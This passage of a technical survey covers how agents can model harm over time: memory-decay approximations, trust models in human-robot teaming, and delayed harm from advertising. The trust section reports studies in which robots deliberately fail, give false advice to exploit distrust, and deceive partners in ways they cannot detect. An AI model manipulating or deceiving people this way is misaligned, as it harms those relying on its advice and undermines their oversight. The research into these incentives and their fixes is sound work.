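The approximation fails outside the fitted range because any finite sum of fading exponentials eventually falls faster than a power law. The four-term sum is 26 percent too low after a year and 83 percent too low after 1,000 days. A designer therefore has to decide in advance how long the harm might matter. The designer also has to choose a shortest delay, because 1/√t grows without limit as t approaches zero, while any real harm stays finite.

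### Shortcuts in ACT-R

ACT-R modellers faced the same storage problem and mostly solved it differently. Petrov (2006), in *Computationally Efficient Approximation of the Base-Level Learning Equation in ACT-R*, describes the exact equation as expensive in both memory and processor time. The standard shortcut stores only the number of uses n and the time L since the first one. As Dimov explains, it assumes that the uses were evenly spaced and replaces the sum inside the logarithm with

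n · L^(−d) / (1 − d),

which is 2n/√L when d is 0.5. Petrov objects that this misses the temporary boost after each use. The improved version keeps the times of the most recent uses and assumes even spacing only for the older ones. If it keeps just the latest use, at age t₁, and the first was at age tₙ, the sum for d = 0.5 becomes

1/√t₁ + 2(n − 1)/(√tₙ + √t₁).

*Activation-Guided Graph Retrieval for Cognitive Memory Reconstruction in Language Model Systems* (2026) calculates a memory's strength from a count and the time since a qualifying event. It presents the formula as an engineering approximation and doesn't claim that it matches human memory. If we leave out the term for importance and take the event to be the latest use, the strength for a decay of 0.5 is (n + 1)/√(t₁ + 1), where n is the count and t₁ is the time since that use.

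To compare the methods, suppose someone uses a memory once a day for 100 days, most recently yesterday, and then not at all for 30 days.

| Method | What it stores | Strength now | After 30 days without use | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact sum | 100 dates | 18.6 | 11.8 | 63% |
| Standard shortcut | Count, first use | 20.0 | 17.5 | 88% |
| Petrov's version | Count, first use, latest use | 19.0 | 11.8 | 62% |
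| Language-model memory | Count, latest use | 71.4 | 17.9 | 25% |
| Four fading levels | Four levels | 18.7 | 11.8 | 63% |

The absolute numbers in the fourth row matter little because a program can rescale them, but the share that remains determines how fast the memory seems to fade. If the level measured harm, the standard shortcut would greatly underestimate recovery and the language-model formula would overestimate it.

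Petrov's version is nearly exact here because the uses were evenly spaced. If 99 had been 100 days ago and one yesterday, the exact strength would be 10.9. The four levels would give 10.8, but Petrov's formula would still give 19. An accurate estimate for memories used in bursts therefore requires either the levels or more of the original dates.

*A Comparison of Approximations for Base-Level Activation in ACT-R* (Fisher, Houpt and Gunzelmann, 2018) found that Petrov's version was more accurate than the standard shortcut, handled uneven spacing better, and could run equally fast. It also found that the standard shortcut is unsuitable for measuring how fast a person forgets, because a higher decay parameter doesn't always lower the computed strength. With L = 100, for example, decay parameters of 0.6 and 0.9 both give a strength of 0.158 per use, so a researcher who fitted this formula to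 a person's data might be unable to tell how fast that person forgets.

Even the exact sum omits the spacing effect, in which people remember an item less well after a cluster of viewings than after the same number spread over time. *Rapid Prototyping of Event-Driven Contextual Memory in the ACT-Up Cognitive Architecture* (2026) therefore gives each trace a weight chosen to bring activation back to a target level a short time later, so a viewing adds little when the memory is already strong. The four levels could still represent this, because the program can compute the memory's current strength from them and use it to decide how much to add.

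### Flashcard schedulers that restart the clock

Flashcard programs also predict forgetting, using only a few numbers per card. Duolingo's half-life regression, which Settles and Meeder described in *A Trainable Spaced Repetition Model for Language Learning* (2016), models the chance of recalling a word t days after the last practice as an exponential, 2^(−t/H). The half-life H depends partly on how often the learner got the word right or wrong.

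The Free Spaced Repetition Scheduler (FSRS), which the flashcard program Anki offers, uses a power-law curve instead. In its fifth version the chance of recall is

R = (1 + 19t/(81S))^(−1/2),

where t is the number of days since the last review and S is the card's *stability*, the time for R to fall to 90 percent. The program stores S, a difficulty score and the date of the last review. After each review it computes a new S from the old S, the difficulty, R and the learner's answer, and then t starts again from zero. A successful review raises S more when R was low, so spaced reviews help more than clustered ones.

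FSRS can use a power law without the full list of review dates because each review replaces the old curve with a new one. Two cards with the same S, difficulty and time since review therefore have the same predicted future, whatever their earlier histories. The full list becomes necessary when many power-law traces are added together, as in ACT-R, which keeps every old curve and adds another at each review.

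A designer could model hurt as FSRS models memory, so that a new insult would restart the fading of everything before it and might also make the hurt last longer, or as ACT-R does, so that old insults would keep fading on their own schedules. The first model needs fewer variables, but only because it makes an assumption about people that may be wrong. FSRS gets regular corrections because every review tests whether the learner remembers the card, but an assistant rarely gets such clear evidence of whether someone is still hurt.

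### Measuring hurt before choosing a curve

To choose between these models, a designer can run the two-learner comparison on people, using one group with a single recent upset and another with several older ones, where both report the same level of hurt or distrust today. If the two groups then recover at the same rate, one exponential level may be enough, but if the group with older upsets recovers more slowly, the model needs more than the present level. A second comparison, between people with an old upset and people with the same old upset plus a new one, would show whether the new upset only adds its own hurt or also changes how the old hurt fades. The designer should follow the same individuals over time, since group averages can create a long tail.

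The delays tested matter as much as the groups. Anderson and Schooler say that an adequate test of a forgetting curve needs a wide range of delays. To show why, the table compares the FSRS curve, for a stability of ten days, with an exponential that matches it at the start and on day 10.

| Days | Power-law curve | Exponential | Error of the exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 94.6% | 94.9% | +0.3% |
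| 10 | 90.0% | 90.0% | 0 |
| 30 | 76.6% | 72.9% | −5% |
| 100 | 54.7% | 34.9% | −36% |
| 365 | 32.3% | 2.1% | −93% |

No realistic survey of hurt feelings could detect a difference of 0.3 percent, so both curves would fit ten days of data equally well. If hurt faded along the power-law curve, an agent using the exponential would treat it as nine tenths gone after 219 days, although fading that much would take more than 11 years. Under level pricing, the agent would be charged almost nothing for most of the harm's duration.

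Late measurements are still needed when the fitted curve is a power law. Hermann Ebbinghaus, who published the first forgetting curve in 1885, measured how much less work it took to relearn lists of syllables than to learn them the first time. The saving was 58 percent after about 20 minutes and 44 percent after about an hour. An exponential through these two points predicts a saving of about 2 percent after nine hours, and a power law predicts about 26 percent. The measured saving was 36 percent. After 31 days it was still 21 percent, more than twice what the power law predicts. A study of lost trust that can take only five measurements would do better to take them after 1, 3, 10, 30 and 100 days than on five days of the first week.

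## Trust in robots: a hidden level that the agent can move on purpose

Someone who distrusts a robot may stop it from picking up a wine glass or ignore its warning of danger. An agent can plan better if its state includes the person's trust, but it can then calculate how its actions will change that trust. If distrust raises its reward, the agent may cause it on purpose.

### Two counters

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, describe trust with two counters, α for good experiences and β for bad ones. Each success by the robot adds a weight w_s to α, and each failure adds a weight w_f to β. Predicted trust is the good share of all experience,

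α / (α + β).

This is the mean of a beta distribution, which gives the model its name. Suppose the counters start at 10 and 5, each success adds 1, and each failure adds 3.

| | α | β | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 5 | 0.67 |
| After one failure | 10 | 8 | 0.56 |
| After three successes | 13 | 8 | 0.62 |
| After six successes | 16 | 8 | 0.67 |

Without the failure, six successes would have raised trust to 0.76. Undoing one failure takes (w_f/w_s) × (α/β) successes, which is 3 × 2 = 6 here. At a trust of 0.9 it would take 27, so the more a robot is trusted, the more successes it needs to recover from a failure.

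The model doesn't include time, so a month without the robot changes neither counter. Lost trust is therefore not a recovering harm, and only further successes restore it. It is a saturating harm, since three failures in a row lower trust by 0.11, then 0.08, then 0.06. A robot that people already distrust therefore loses little trust by failing again.

Trust also changes less as experience grows. With counters of 100 and 50, trust is again 0.67, but a failure lowers it by only 0.013. The two counters together are therefore a sufficient statistic, but trust alone is not, just as a memory's present strength didn't determine how fast it would fade.

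### How well the counters fit people

Guo and Yang tested the model on 39 people who worked with simulated drones and reported their trust after each of 100 trials. The model's typical error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 and 0.139 for two earlier models. The failure weight was usually larger than the success weight. Some people didn't fit the pattern. Four reported almost no trust throughout, and others reported changes in trust that were too sharp for the model to follow. The experiment lasted about an hour, so it can't show whether trust recovers over days.

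*Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) also found that failures change trust more than successes do. Average trust rose from 65.3 to 76.5 after a robot made a successful delivery, then fell to 57.0 after a failure. According to *Clustering Human Trust Dynamics for Customized Real-time Prediction* (2021), trust typically rises less after errors than it did when people first got to know the system. The two counters reproduce this only if experience has grown enough between those first interactions and the errors. In the example above, a success just before the failure would add 0.021, and one just after it adds 0.023.

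The model also gives every failure the same weight. Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, showed 326 people videos of a robot that was supposed to put a water bottle in the trash, and let them bet on the robot or a coin toss. On a scale from −5 to 5, confidence in the robot fell by 3.4 when it couldn't grasp the bottle but by only 0.7 when it threw away a stapler instead, although the evidence for differences between types of failure was weak. When the robot threw away a reusable thermos, 42 percent of viewers thought it had succeeded, so a trust counter has to record what people perceive as failure. After two more videos in which the robot succeeded, people again considered it reliable, whatever the earlier failure.

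### Inferring trust from what people do

A robot can't measure a person's trust with a questionnaire after every action, so Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018), in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, treat trust as a hidden part of the state. They call their model a trust-POMDP. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which the agent can't see the whole state. The agent keeps a probability for each possible value of the hidden part and updates these probabilities after each observation.

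In their task, a robot clears three plastic bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass from a table. Each time it reaches for an object, a person either lets it continue or steps in and picks up the object. Suppose the robot assigns equal probability to high and low trust, and people let it take the glass 80 percent of the time if their trust is high and 20 percent if it is low. If the person lets it take the glass, the robot's probability of high trust rises from 50 to 80 percent.

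The team earns 1 point if the robot clears a bottle, 2 for the can and 3 for the glass, but nothing if the person intervenes. It loses no points if the robot drops a bottle, 4 if it drops the can and 9 if it breaks the glass. Chen and colleagues used data from 222 people to learn how trust changes and how it affects interventions. They then compared the trust-POMDP robot with one that ignored trust and took the most valuable object first. The trust-POMDP robot began with the bottles, which people let it handle even when they trusted it little, and left the glass until last.

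The robot earned significantly more points with this order, among 201 people who watched videos online and among 20 who worked with a real robot. People intervened on the glass 31 percent less often online and 71 percent less often in the laboratory. The robot never failed in these experiments, so they show an agent raising real people's trust but not lowering it.

### Failing on purpose

Chen and colleagues then simulated a robot that breaks the glass 90 percent of the time. If the person lets it try, the team loses 0.9 × 9 − 0.1 × 3 = 7.8 points on average, so the person should intervene. The researchers also let the robot fail deliberately at any object and cut the reward for a bottle to 0.3.

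The resulting policy starts with the can, to find out how much the person trusts the robot. If the person doesn't intervene, the robot infers that trust is high and deliberately fails at the bottles. When it then reaches for the glass, the person is more likely to stop it. Failing at all three bottles loses at most 0.9 points, so it is worthwhile if it makes the person at least about 12 percentage points more likely to intervene on the glass. With the original reward of 1 point per bottle, the increase would have to be about 38 percentage points. Over 10,000 simulated runs, this policy averaged −1.36 points, compared with −1.65 for a robot that maximised trust.

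Lower trust isn't simply a harm here, because the person was wrong to trust the robot with the glass. A suitable harm curve would rise with the gap between the person's trust and the robot's real ability, whether the person trusts it too much or too little. But the deliberate failures also mislead the person about how well the robot handles bottles.

In a user study from *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust* (Losey and Sadigh, 2019), a person and a robot balanced a pendulum together, and the robot's reward rose with the person's involvement. The robot intentionally unbalanced the pendulum, and people became more involved.

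### A robot that gains from distrust

In *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction*, Guo, Shi and Yang (2021) simulated a person and a robot searching 15 sites in a town for threats. The robot scans each site first, then advises the person whether to wear protective gear, which is slow to put on. The costs below use the study's weights for health and time.

| | Gear | No gear |
|---|---|---|
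| Threat | 61 | 110 |
| No threat | 50 | 6 |

The simulation uses the Beta model, with weights of 10 for a success and 20 for a failure. The paper's printed update rule swaps success and failure, but its other results match Guo and Yang's version. The person follows the robot's advice with a probability equal to their trust. The researchers compared two assumptions about what the person does otherwise. Under *disuse*, the person ignores the robot and relies on an earlier, less accurate report about the site. Under *reverse psychology*, the person does the opposite of what the robot recommends.

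Suppose trust is one third, the person follows the reverse-psychology model, and the robot is certain there is a threat. If it recommends gear, the person wears it one time in three. If it recommends no gear, the person wears it two times in three, which saves about 16 points on average. Trust falls when the person finds the threat and sees that the advice was wrong, so recommending no gear at the next site makes the person even more likely to wear it.

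The robot can get the action it wants with probability T or 1 − T, whichever is larger, where T is trust. A trust of 0.1 is therefore as useful to the robot as 0.9, and 0.5 is the worst level. Because failures weigh more than successes, the robot can move away from 0.5 fastest by lowering trust. With both counters at 100, a failure lowers trust from 0.5 to 0.455, while a success raises it only to 0.524. Guo and colleagues found that a robot rewarded only for the mission gives bad advice even when trust is slightly above 0.5.

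Under the disuse assumption, the robot doesn't do this. Its scan is better than the person's report, so the team does better when the person believes the robot. This result depends on the robot's confidence in its own scan. When the researchers had the robot plan as if the report were the better guide, low trust became more valuable than high trust.

To correct the manipulation, they added a bonus whenever trust rose because the robot's advice proved right. At site k the bonus is 80/(1 + e^(k/2)), which is about 30 points at the first site, 6 at the fifth and less than 0.1 at the last. The first bonus outweighs the 16 points the robot could save by giving bad advice, but at the last site the robot still deceives a distrustful person.

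The next table gives averages over 10,000 simulated missions in which the robot's scans were accurate and trust started at 0.33. Scores closer to zero are better.

| Robot's reward | Robot assumes distrustful people | What they really do | Mission score | Final trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mission only | Do the opposite | Do the opposite | −768 | 0.22 |
| Mission only | Do the opposite | Ignore it | −809 | 0.22 |
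| Mission only | Ignore it | Do the opposite | −878 | 0.48 |
| Mission only | Ignore it | Ignore it | −711 | 0.48 |
| Mission and trust | Do the opposite | Do the opposite | −833 | 0.35 |
| Mission and trust | Do the opposite | Ignore it | −763 | 0.35 |

If people do the opposite of what the robot recommends, assuming so raises the robot's score by 110 points. If they ignore its recommendations, the same assumption lowers the score by 98 points, and trust ends just as low. The manipulative robot scored better from a starting trust of 0.33 than from 0.67, where it averaged −798. The bonus lowers the score by 65 points when the assumption is right and raises it by 46 when the assumption is wrong. The bonus mainly keeps trust from falling, and trust ends close to where it began.

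Including trust in the state let the robot account for distrust when planning, but the mission reward gave it no reason to avoid causing distrust. Unless causing the harm already lowers the task reward, the robot also needs a penalty for the harm or, as here, a bonus for avoiding it.

Nobody has shown that this robot's manipulation would work on people. In *Clustering Trust Dynamics in a Human-Robot Sequential Decision-Making Task* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2022), 45 people searched 100 simulated houses with a robot that assumed reverse psychology and received a bonus for trust. The Beta model predicted their reported trust with a typical error of 0.127. But every participant worked with a robot that received the bonus, so the experiment couldn't show what the robot would have done to them without the bonus.

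### Deception that trust doesn't register

A reward for trust can also teach an agent to deceive people when they won't find out. In *ToP-ToM*, Yu, Serhan and Cangelosi (2023) simulated a card game in which an opponent lays cards face down and may lie about them. A robot that knows the truth advises its human partner whether to challenge. When the partner's trust in the robot is low, the partner tends to do the opposite of what it advises. The researchers trained three robots, each with a different reward, on 8,000 simulated games and counted how often each one used reverse psychology successfully.

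| Robot's reward | Correct decisions, low trust | Correct decisions, high trust | Reverse psychology, opponent lying | Reverse psychology, opponent honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team result | 73% | 74% | 3,484 | 454 |
| Team result and trust | 54% | 70% | 1,338 | 1,547 |
| Team result, and trust only when it is low | 42% | 72% | 192 | 1,468 |

If the opponent is lying and the robot advises against a challenge, the partner challenges anyway and the cards expose the bad advice. If the robot recommends challenging an honest opponent, the partner declines and the cards stay face down, so the partner never learns that the advice was bad and trust doesn't change. The reward in the last row cut the total number of deceptions by more than half but tripled the number that the partner couldn't detect. Yu and colleagues regard this as a good balance between trust and team performance. A designer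 who wants honest advice would have to penalise the false advice itself, which the program can check even when the partner can't. Rewarding trust also led to poor decisions. In the last row 42 percent were correct, compared with 53 percent for random advice with low trust.

Newer work also includes what people believe in the cost function. *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* (2026), a controller for robots that negotiate traffic with people, adds a cost for erratic behavior because earlier methods that maximized influence often became unpredictable and lost people's trust.

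*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) describes an alternative to penalizing the harm. The designer marks part of the state as delicate, and the agent may respond to that part but may not use it as a means to an end. In the paper's example, an agent could reach its goal faster by pushing a person off a path and into a river. The agent evaluates its plans as if the person would stay on the path whatever it did, so pushing gains it nothing and it takes the longer route.

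If trust were the delicate part of the search task, the robot would plan as if its advice left trust unchanged. It would have no reason to lower trust to gain an advantage at later sites, but it also couldn't plan to build trust, as the table-clearing robot did by starting with the bottles. It could still give bad advice to someone who already distrusted it, since that helps immediately.

### When the task itself protects trust

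An agent may protect trust without a separate reward for doing so if it needs people to follow its advice. *Effect of Adapting to Human Preferences on Trust in Human-Robot Teaming* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2023) assumes that people who distrust the robot choose for themselves and are more likely to pick the option they expect to be better. Under this assumption, the paper states, the manipulation disappears without an added reward, provided the robot and the person weigh health against time in the same way. In an experiment with 12 students, participants trusted the robot most when it learned and adopted their priorities. The experiment measured trust and agreement but didn't test for manipulation.

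How far ahead the agent plans also matters. *Personalized and Trust-Aware Health Recommendation Policies for a Construction Workplace* (Mollabagher, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) simulates a program that advises construction workers to take breaks. The state contains a worker's health and trust in the program, and the worker follows advice with probability equal to that trust. At each step, perhaps an hour, taking a break multiplies the worker's loss of health by 0.7, and continuing to work multiplies it by 1.2. The program's cost combines lost health and lost working time, with no term for trust.

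At a health loss of 0.2, a break lowers the next step's health cost by 0.05 but adds a cost of 0.10 in lost work. The benefit exceeds the cost only over later steps, because untreated losses keep growing. The researchers compared a program that plans two steps ahead with one that uses reinforcement learning to minimise long-run costs. For one type of worker, the short-term program gave no advice until the health loss was large. Meanwhile, the worker lost trust in the program because it had given no warning. The long-term program gave advice from the start and gradually built trust.

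For a worker whose trust changed twice as much at each step, the long-term program's early advice left both trust and health lower than under the short-term program, but the long-term program later overtook the short-term one. It had lower total costs for most of the 121 types of worker, although the short-term program sometimes did better. Repeating the training with two other random seeds gave similar results.

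The long-term program builds trust early because a worker who trusts it will take more breaks later. But planning ahead doesn't protect people when the agent benefits from distrust. The robot in the search task would lower trust to gain an advantage at later sites, because it planned for all the remaining sites.

The workplace model also has an odd rule that advice raises trust only if the worker's health loss afterwards is at or above a personal threshold. If the threshold and the current loss are both 0.2, a worker who takes the advised break ends at 0.14 and loses trust, as if the warning had been unnecessary, while one who ignores the advice ends at 0.24 and gains trust. If a designer added a reward for trust, the program could earn that reward by letting the loss rise above about 0.29, where all advice increases trust whether or not the worker follows it. The workers so far are all simulated,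 but Mollabagher and colleagues plan to test the simulator with real ones, who may not lose trust in advice that works.

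## Advertising load: harm that outlasts the agent's planning horizon

The program that advised construction workers built trust early only when it planned far enough ahead. In online advertising, companies have measured how far ahead an agent might have to plan, and in one case it was more than a year. An ad earns money immediately, but its harm comes later, as people learn to ignore ads, use the service less or leave. An agent with a discount factor of 0.99 that makes 20 decisions a day plans only about five days ahead, so it can miss most of this harm even if its state includes an accurate harm level.

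### Separating a habit from today's ads

Google's search engine earns money when people click on ads. People click less after seeing many poor ads, which Google's researchers call ads blindness, and click more after seeing good ones. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang explain in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* why an ordinary experiment measures these changes badly. If one group sees more ads than another for three months, the groups differ both in the ads they see today and in the habits they have formed. The effect of today's ads is often much larger than the effect of habit, and it shifts with the season and with other updates to the system. Hohnhold and colleagues found it practically impossible to remove those shifts by modelling.

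The researchers changed the experiment instead. One group gets the new ad system every day. Each day they also pick a second group at random from a large pool that normally gets the old system, and give it the new one for that day only. Both groups get the same treatment that day, so any difference in clicks comes from their past. The groups have the same exposure x but different harm levels h. A simpler design treats both groups identically after the experiment ends and looks for a remaining difference, but the researchers learn nothing until the end.

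The daily comparison can fail if the system personalises what it shows, because the system will also have adapted to the first group's behavior. *Causal Estimation of User Learning in Personalized Systems* (Munro, Jones and colleagues, 2023) shows that the design is biased in this case and proposes alternatives.

Google's team followed ten changes to the number and ranking of ads. After each change, people's average willingness to click moved towards a new stable value along a roughly exponential curve, and one learning rate fitted all ten curves reasonably well. A level updated by the rule h′ = ρh + x behaves the same way when exposure is constant. The curves are population averages, though, so they could combine fast and slow learners, as averaged forgetting curves do.

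The studies usually exposed people to the change for about three months. The long-term effects were strong on smartphones, and Google cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years. Hohnhold and colleagues report that the cut benefited both users and the business.

### LinkedIn, Pandora and Facebook

*Measuring Long-term Impact of Ads on LinkedIn Feed* (Yan, Tiwana and colleagues, 2019) used a similar design and found a smaller delayed effect. The experiment varied the minimum gap between ads in the news feed from 3 to 9, with 6 as the usual setting. Over three months, people who saw denser ads became less likely to click on them, but this change was much smaller than the immediate drop in clicks. Most of the long-term effects were still growing when they were reported. Daily visitors settled into new habits quickly, while people who rarely visited took longer.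 Perhaps people learn with each visit rather than each day. If so, a level that changes with calendar time would be wrong for both groups.

At the internet radio service Pandora, the delayed effect of ads on listening was larger than the immediate one. *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes a 21-month experiment with almost 35 million listeners. It compared nine schedules of 3 to 12 ads an hour, with three, four or six breaks an hour and an average of 1, 1.5 or 2 ads in each. But the heaviest group heard only a little more than twice as many ads as the lightest, partly because Pandora didn't always have a suitable ad to play. Listeners were three times as sensitive to the number of ads as a month-long experiment would have shown. Goli and colleagues suggest that people need time to notice a change in advertising, and that listening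 is a habit that weakens gradually.

Listeners responded mainly to the total number of ads and little to their spacing within the hour, though they slightly preferred shorter, more frequent breaks. *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2024) summarizes the experiment and reports that listening time fell linearly as the number of ads rose. A linear harm curve is therefore a fair approximation for Pandora, and most of the difficulty comes from the delay in the harm.

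Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied Facebook, which since 2013 has kept a small random share of its users, 0.5 percent at the time of the study, free of almost all ads. In 2022 they asked 53,166 people with and without ads whether they would give up Facebook for a month for a sum of money, and paid some of those who accepted. The median price was $31.95 for people without ads and $31.04 for people with them, which is not a significant difference. The study would probably have detected a gap of $3.18. People with ads spent 9.4 percent less time on Facebook, so people can spend less time on a service without valuing it less. But the survey covered only people who had used Facebook in the past month, so it missed anyone whom ads had driven away. Five of the seven researchers worked or had worked for Meta, Facebook's owner.

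*Social Media Advertising Loads as Prices* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2026) provides more evidence against a large delayed effect. Its 1,810 participants were Facebook users who installed a browser extension that hid ads for some of them. Hiding 82 percent of the ads raised time on the platform by only 6 percent over six weeks, and the effect on overall engagement was no larger over nineteen weeks. If the ads had built up an aversion with a half-life of 60 days, the effect should have been about twice as large at the end of week 19 as at the end of week 6. Either the ads left little aversion, or it faded much faster or more slowly than that. The extension worked only in desktop browsers, so people could still see ads on their phones.

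For another group, the extension replaced each ad with one meant for someone else, so the number of ads stayed the same. In the long run this group spent 13 percent less time on Facebook. Ad quality mattered more than quantity for these users, which fits Google's finding that people's willingness to click depends on ad quality.

These results don't support a single half-life for all advertising. The next example uses a half-life of 60 days, which is roughly right for Pandora, since an effect with that half-life reaches 29 percent of its final size after a month. Sixty days may be too short, because a later Pandora experiment found that listening took more than a year to stabilise.

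### What a five-day horizon leaves out

Let each ad raise a listener's annoyance by one unit, let a share ρ of the annoyance survive each step, and let every unit cost the same amount per step. As in the advance charge, an agent with discount factor γ gives one ad a weight of 1/(1 − γρ). The full weight, without discounting, is 1/(1 − ρ), so the agent counts this share of the harm:

(1 − ρ)/(1 − γρ).

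With 20 steps a day, a half-life of 60 days is 1,200 steps, so ρ is 2^(−1/1200), or about 0.99942. The full weight is 1,732. At γ = 0.99, the weight in the agent's discounted sum is 94.6, about 5 percent of the full weight.

Suppose each ad earns 3.2 cents and each unit of annoyance costs 0.002 cents per step in lost listening. Each ad eventually costs 3.46 cents, so playing it loses about a quarter of a cent. The agent estimates the cost at only 0.19 cents, so it plays every ad it can.

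The table shows the share of harm that agents with different discount factors would count.

| Half-life of the harm | Full weight | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 | γ = 0.9999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 29 | 78% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 7 days | 202 | 33% | 83% | 98% |
| 60 days | 1,732 | 5.5% | 37% | 85% |
| 1 year | 10,532 | 0.9% | 9% | 49% |

At γ = 0.99, no harm can have a weight above 100. Even a permanent harm, such as pushing a lake past its tipping point, gets only slightly more weight than annoyance that halves every two months.

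The error also changes which ad the agent prefers. A loud ad might cause ten units of annoyance that halve every day, while a subtle ad causes one unit that halves every 60 days. The full weights are 294 for the loud ad and 1,732 for the subtle one, so the subtle ad is almost six times as harmful. The agent counts only 229 for the loud ad and 95 for the subtle one, so it chooses the subtle ad. Multiplying all harm charges by 18 would correct the subtle ad's weight, but it would make the loud ad's weight 14 times too large and leave the agent's preference unchanged.

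More ads on Pandora lead some people to pay for an ad-free subscription and others to listen less, and the first effect is faster. According to *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues*, which reports the later experiment, the effect on subscriptions settled within six months. An agent that maximises revenue within its planning horizon would therefore count more of the gain from extra ads than of the loss.

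Recovery may also be slow. Ebbes, Ascarza and Netzer (2026) found that customers respond less to marketing as a company contacts them more often, and that their responsiveness recovers only modestly over time.

With γ = 0.99, annoyance 60 days from now has about six millionths of the weight of annoyance today. A designer might want later harm to count less, but hardly this much less. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, notes that several researchers treat discounting as a tool for making learning easier. A discount factor chosen for that purpose also determines how much weight a person's discomfort next month receives.

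### Planning further ahead

The obvious remedy is to raise the discount factor. To count 95 percent of the 60-day harm, the agent would need a γ of about 0.99997, which corresponds to a horizon of four and a half years.

This makes learning harder. If rewards vary randomly and independently from step to step, the variance of their discounted total is proportional to 1/(1 − γ²), which is about 50 at γ = 0.99 and 5,000 at 0.9999. The agent therefore needs about 100 times as many samples to detect an ad's immediate revenue. The slow harm becomes a little easier to detect, because its weight grows about 16-fold while the standard deviation of the noise grows tenfold. Planning with a known model is also slower. Each round of updates to a table of values is guaranteed only to multiply the largest error by γ, so halving the error can take 69 rounds at γ = 0.99 and 6,931 at 0.9999.

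An agent can also maximise its average reward per step without discounting, as in the 2026 method for tasks that never end. Lasting annoyance from a regular stream of ads then counts in full. But an average over an endless run ignores anything temporary, so a year of heavy advertising followed by normal service has the same long-run average as normal service throughout. Such methods also usually assume that the agent can return to a good state after a mistake, but a listener who has deleted the app may never come back.

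### Charging for the future today

If the designer knows the half-life and the harm curve is linear, they can charge the agent the full 3.46 cents up front instead of giving it a longer horizon. Even an agent that optimized only for the present step would then refuse an ad that earned 3.2 cents.

A version of this charge works for bent curves when the state includes the harm level. Let G(h) be the total harm that a level h will still cause, without discounting, if no more ads play. When an ad raises the level from ρh to ρh + x, the agent pays

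G(ρh + x) − G(ρh).

For example, if the level halves each step and the harm per step is h², the total harm from level h with no further ads is G(h) = 4h²/3. A first ad raises the level from 0 to 1 and has a cost of 4/3. A second ad one step later raises the level from 0.5 to 1.5 and has a cost of 8/3, for a total of 4. The actual harm is also 4, with 1 in the first step and 2.25 + 0.56 + 0.14 + … = 3 afterwards. Waiting has zero cost, while an action that speeds up recovery has a negative cost equal to the harm it prevents.

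Discounting still affects how the agent weighs later per-step costs. If the harm curve accelerates, today's ad makes next month's ads more harmful, and an agent with a short horizon largely ignores this.

The charge is only as accurate as the estimate of recovery. If the half-life is 120 days instead of 60, the correct charge doubles. Under ordinary level pricing, the same change would raise the weight for an agent with γ = 0.99 only from 94.6 to 97.2, so the agent would behave almost the same with either estimate. Once the agent is charged for all the harm in advance, an error in the half-life directly affects its decisions.

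### Predicting the long run from a short test

Google's researchers built models that use ad quality to predict long-term changes in how often users click on ads. The company uses these models to judge new experiments without waiting three months. An agent could use such a prediction as part of its reward, and then it wouldn't need a long planning horizon or an explicit half-life.

Hohnhold and colleagues had very few observations because each one required a whole long-term study, and they found the effects of changes to the page's design much harder to predict than the effects of changes to the ads. An agent that searches for high predicted scores may find actions unlike any in those studies, for which the prediction is least reliable.

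A second approach fits exponential curves to data from a short test and extends them beyond the test period. Simionato, Tonon and colleagues tried this in *Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference for Long-Term Effects and Lifetime Value in A/B Testing* (2026), using simulations based on 14 days of clicks from 41,768 users of a streaming service. They added a hypothetical change that raised clicks at first but also drove some users away.

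| Measure | Estimated effect of the change |
|---|---|
| Clicks in the first week | +0.32 |
| Long-run clicks per active user | +0.02 |
| Total future clicks, counting users who leave | −0.70 |

The long-run figure looks harmless because it excludes users who have left. An average harm level computed only over current users would have the same flaw, since it would fall whenever the most annoyed user left.

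In these simulations, the effects followed the exponential form that the method assumes, and most changed within days. With a 60-day half-life, only 15 percent of the change would happen during a 14-day test, and the method would have to infer the rest from that.

### A separate discount for harm

The designer could instead keep γ = 0.99 for revenue and use 0.9999 for harm. The harm from one ad then comes to 2.95 cents, so playing an ad that earns 3.2 cents looks worthwhile today. Revenue loses about 1 percent of its weight relative to harm with each step into the future, so the agent's best plan is to play nine ads and then stop. But if it replans at every step with the original weights, the current ad always looks worthwhile and the agent never stops, even though each ad loses money in the long run.

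Pitis illustrates this inconsistency with a choice between work and play. Play gives 0.5 per step with a discount factor of 0.5, and work gives 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9.

| Plan | Total value today |
|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 |
| Always work | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 3.18 |

The agent plays today and plans to work from tomorrow. Tomorrow it faces the same choice and plays again, so it ends up following the worst plan in the table. To follow the best plan, it has to remember that it has already played.

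Pitis proves that the problem is general. The proof's conditions are that the combined preferences obey the usual axioms of expected utility, stay consistent over time, and are indifferent between two options whenever every separate objective is. If the objectives can have different discount factors, a reward that depends only on the current state and action cannot always meet these conditions. Combining the objectives makes the reward depend on history, even though each one can be a sum of per-step rewards on its own.

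Adding one variable per objective fixes this. The variable yᵢ starts at 1, and after each step the program multiplies it by γᵢ/γ, where γᵢ is the objective's own discount factor and γ is the overall one. The program also multiplies each objective's reward by its yᵢ. With an overall factor of 0.9, the value of work stays at 0.3 while the value of play falls from 0.5 to 0.28 after one step, so the agent plays once and then works.

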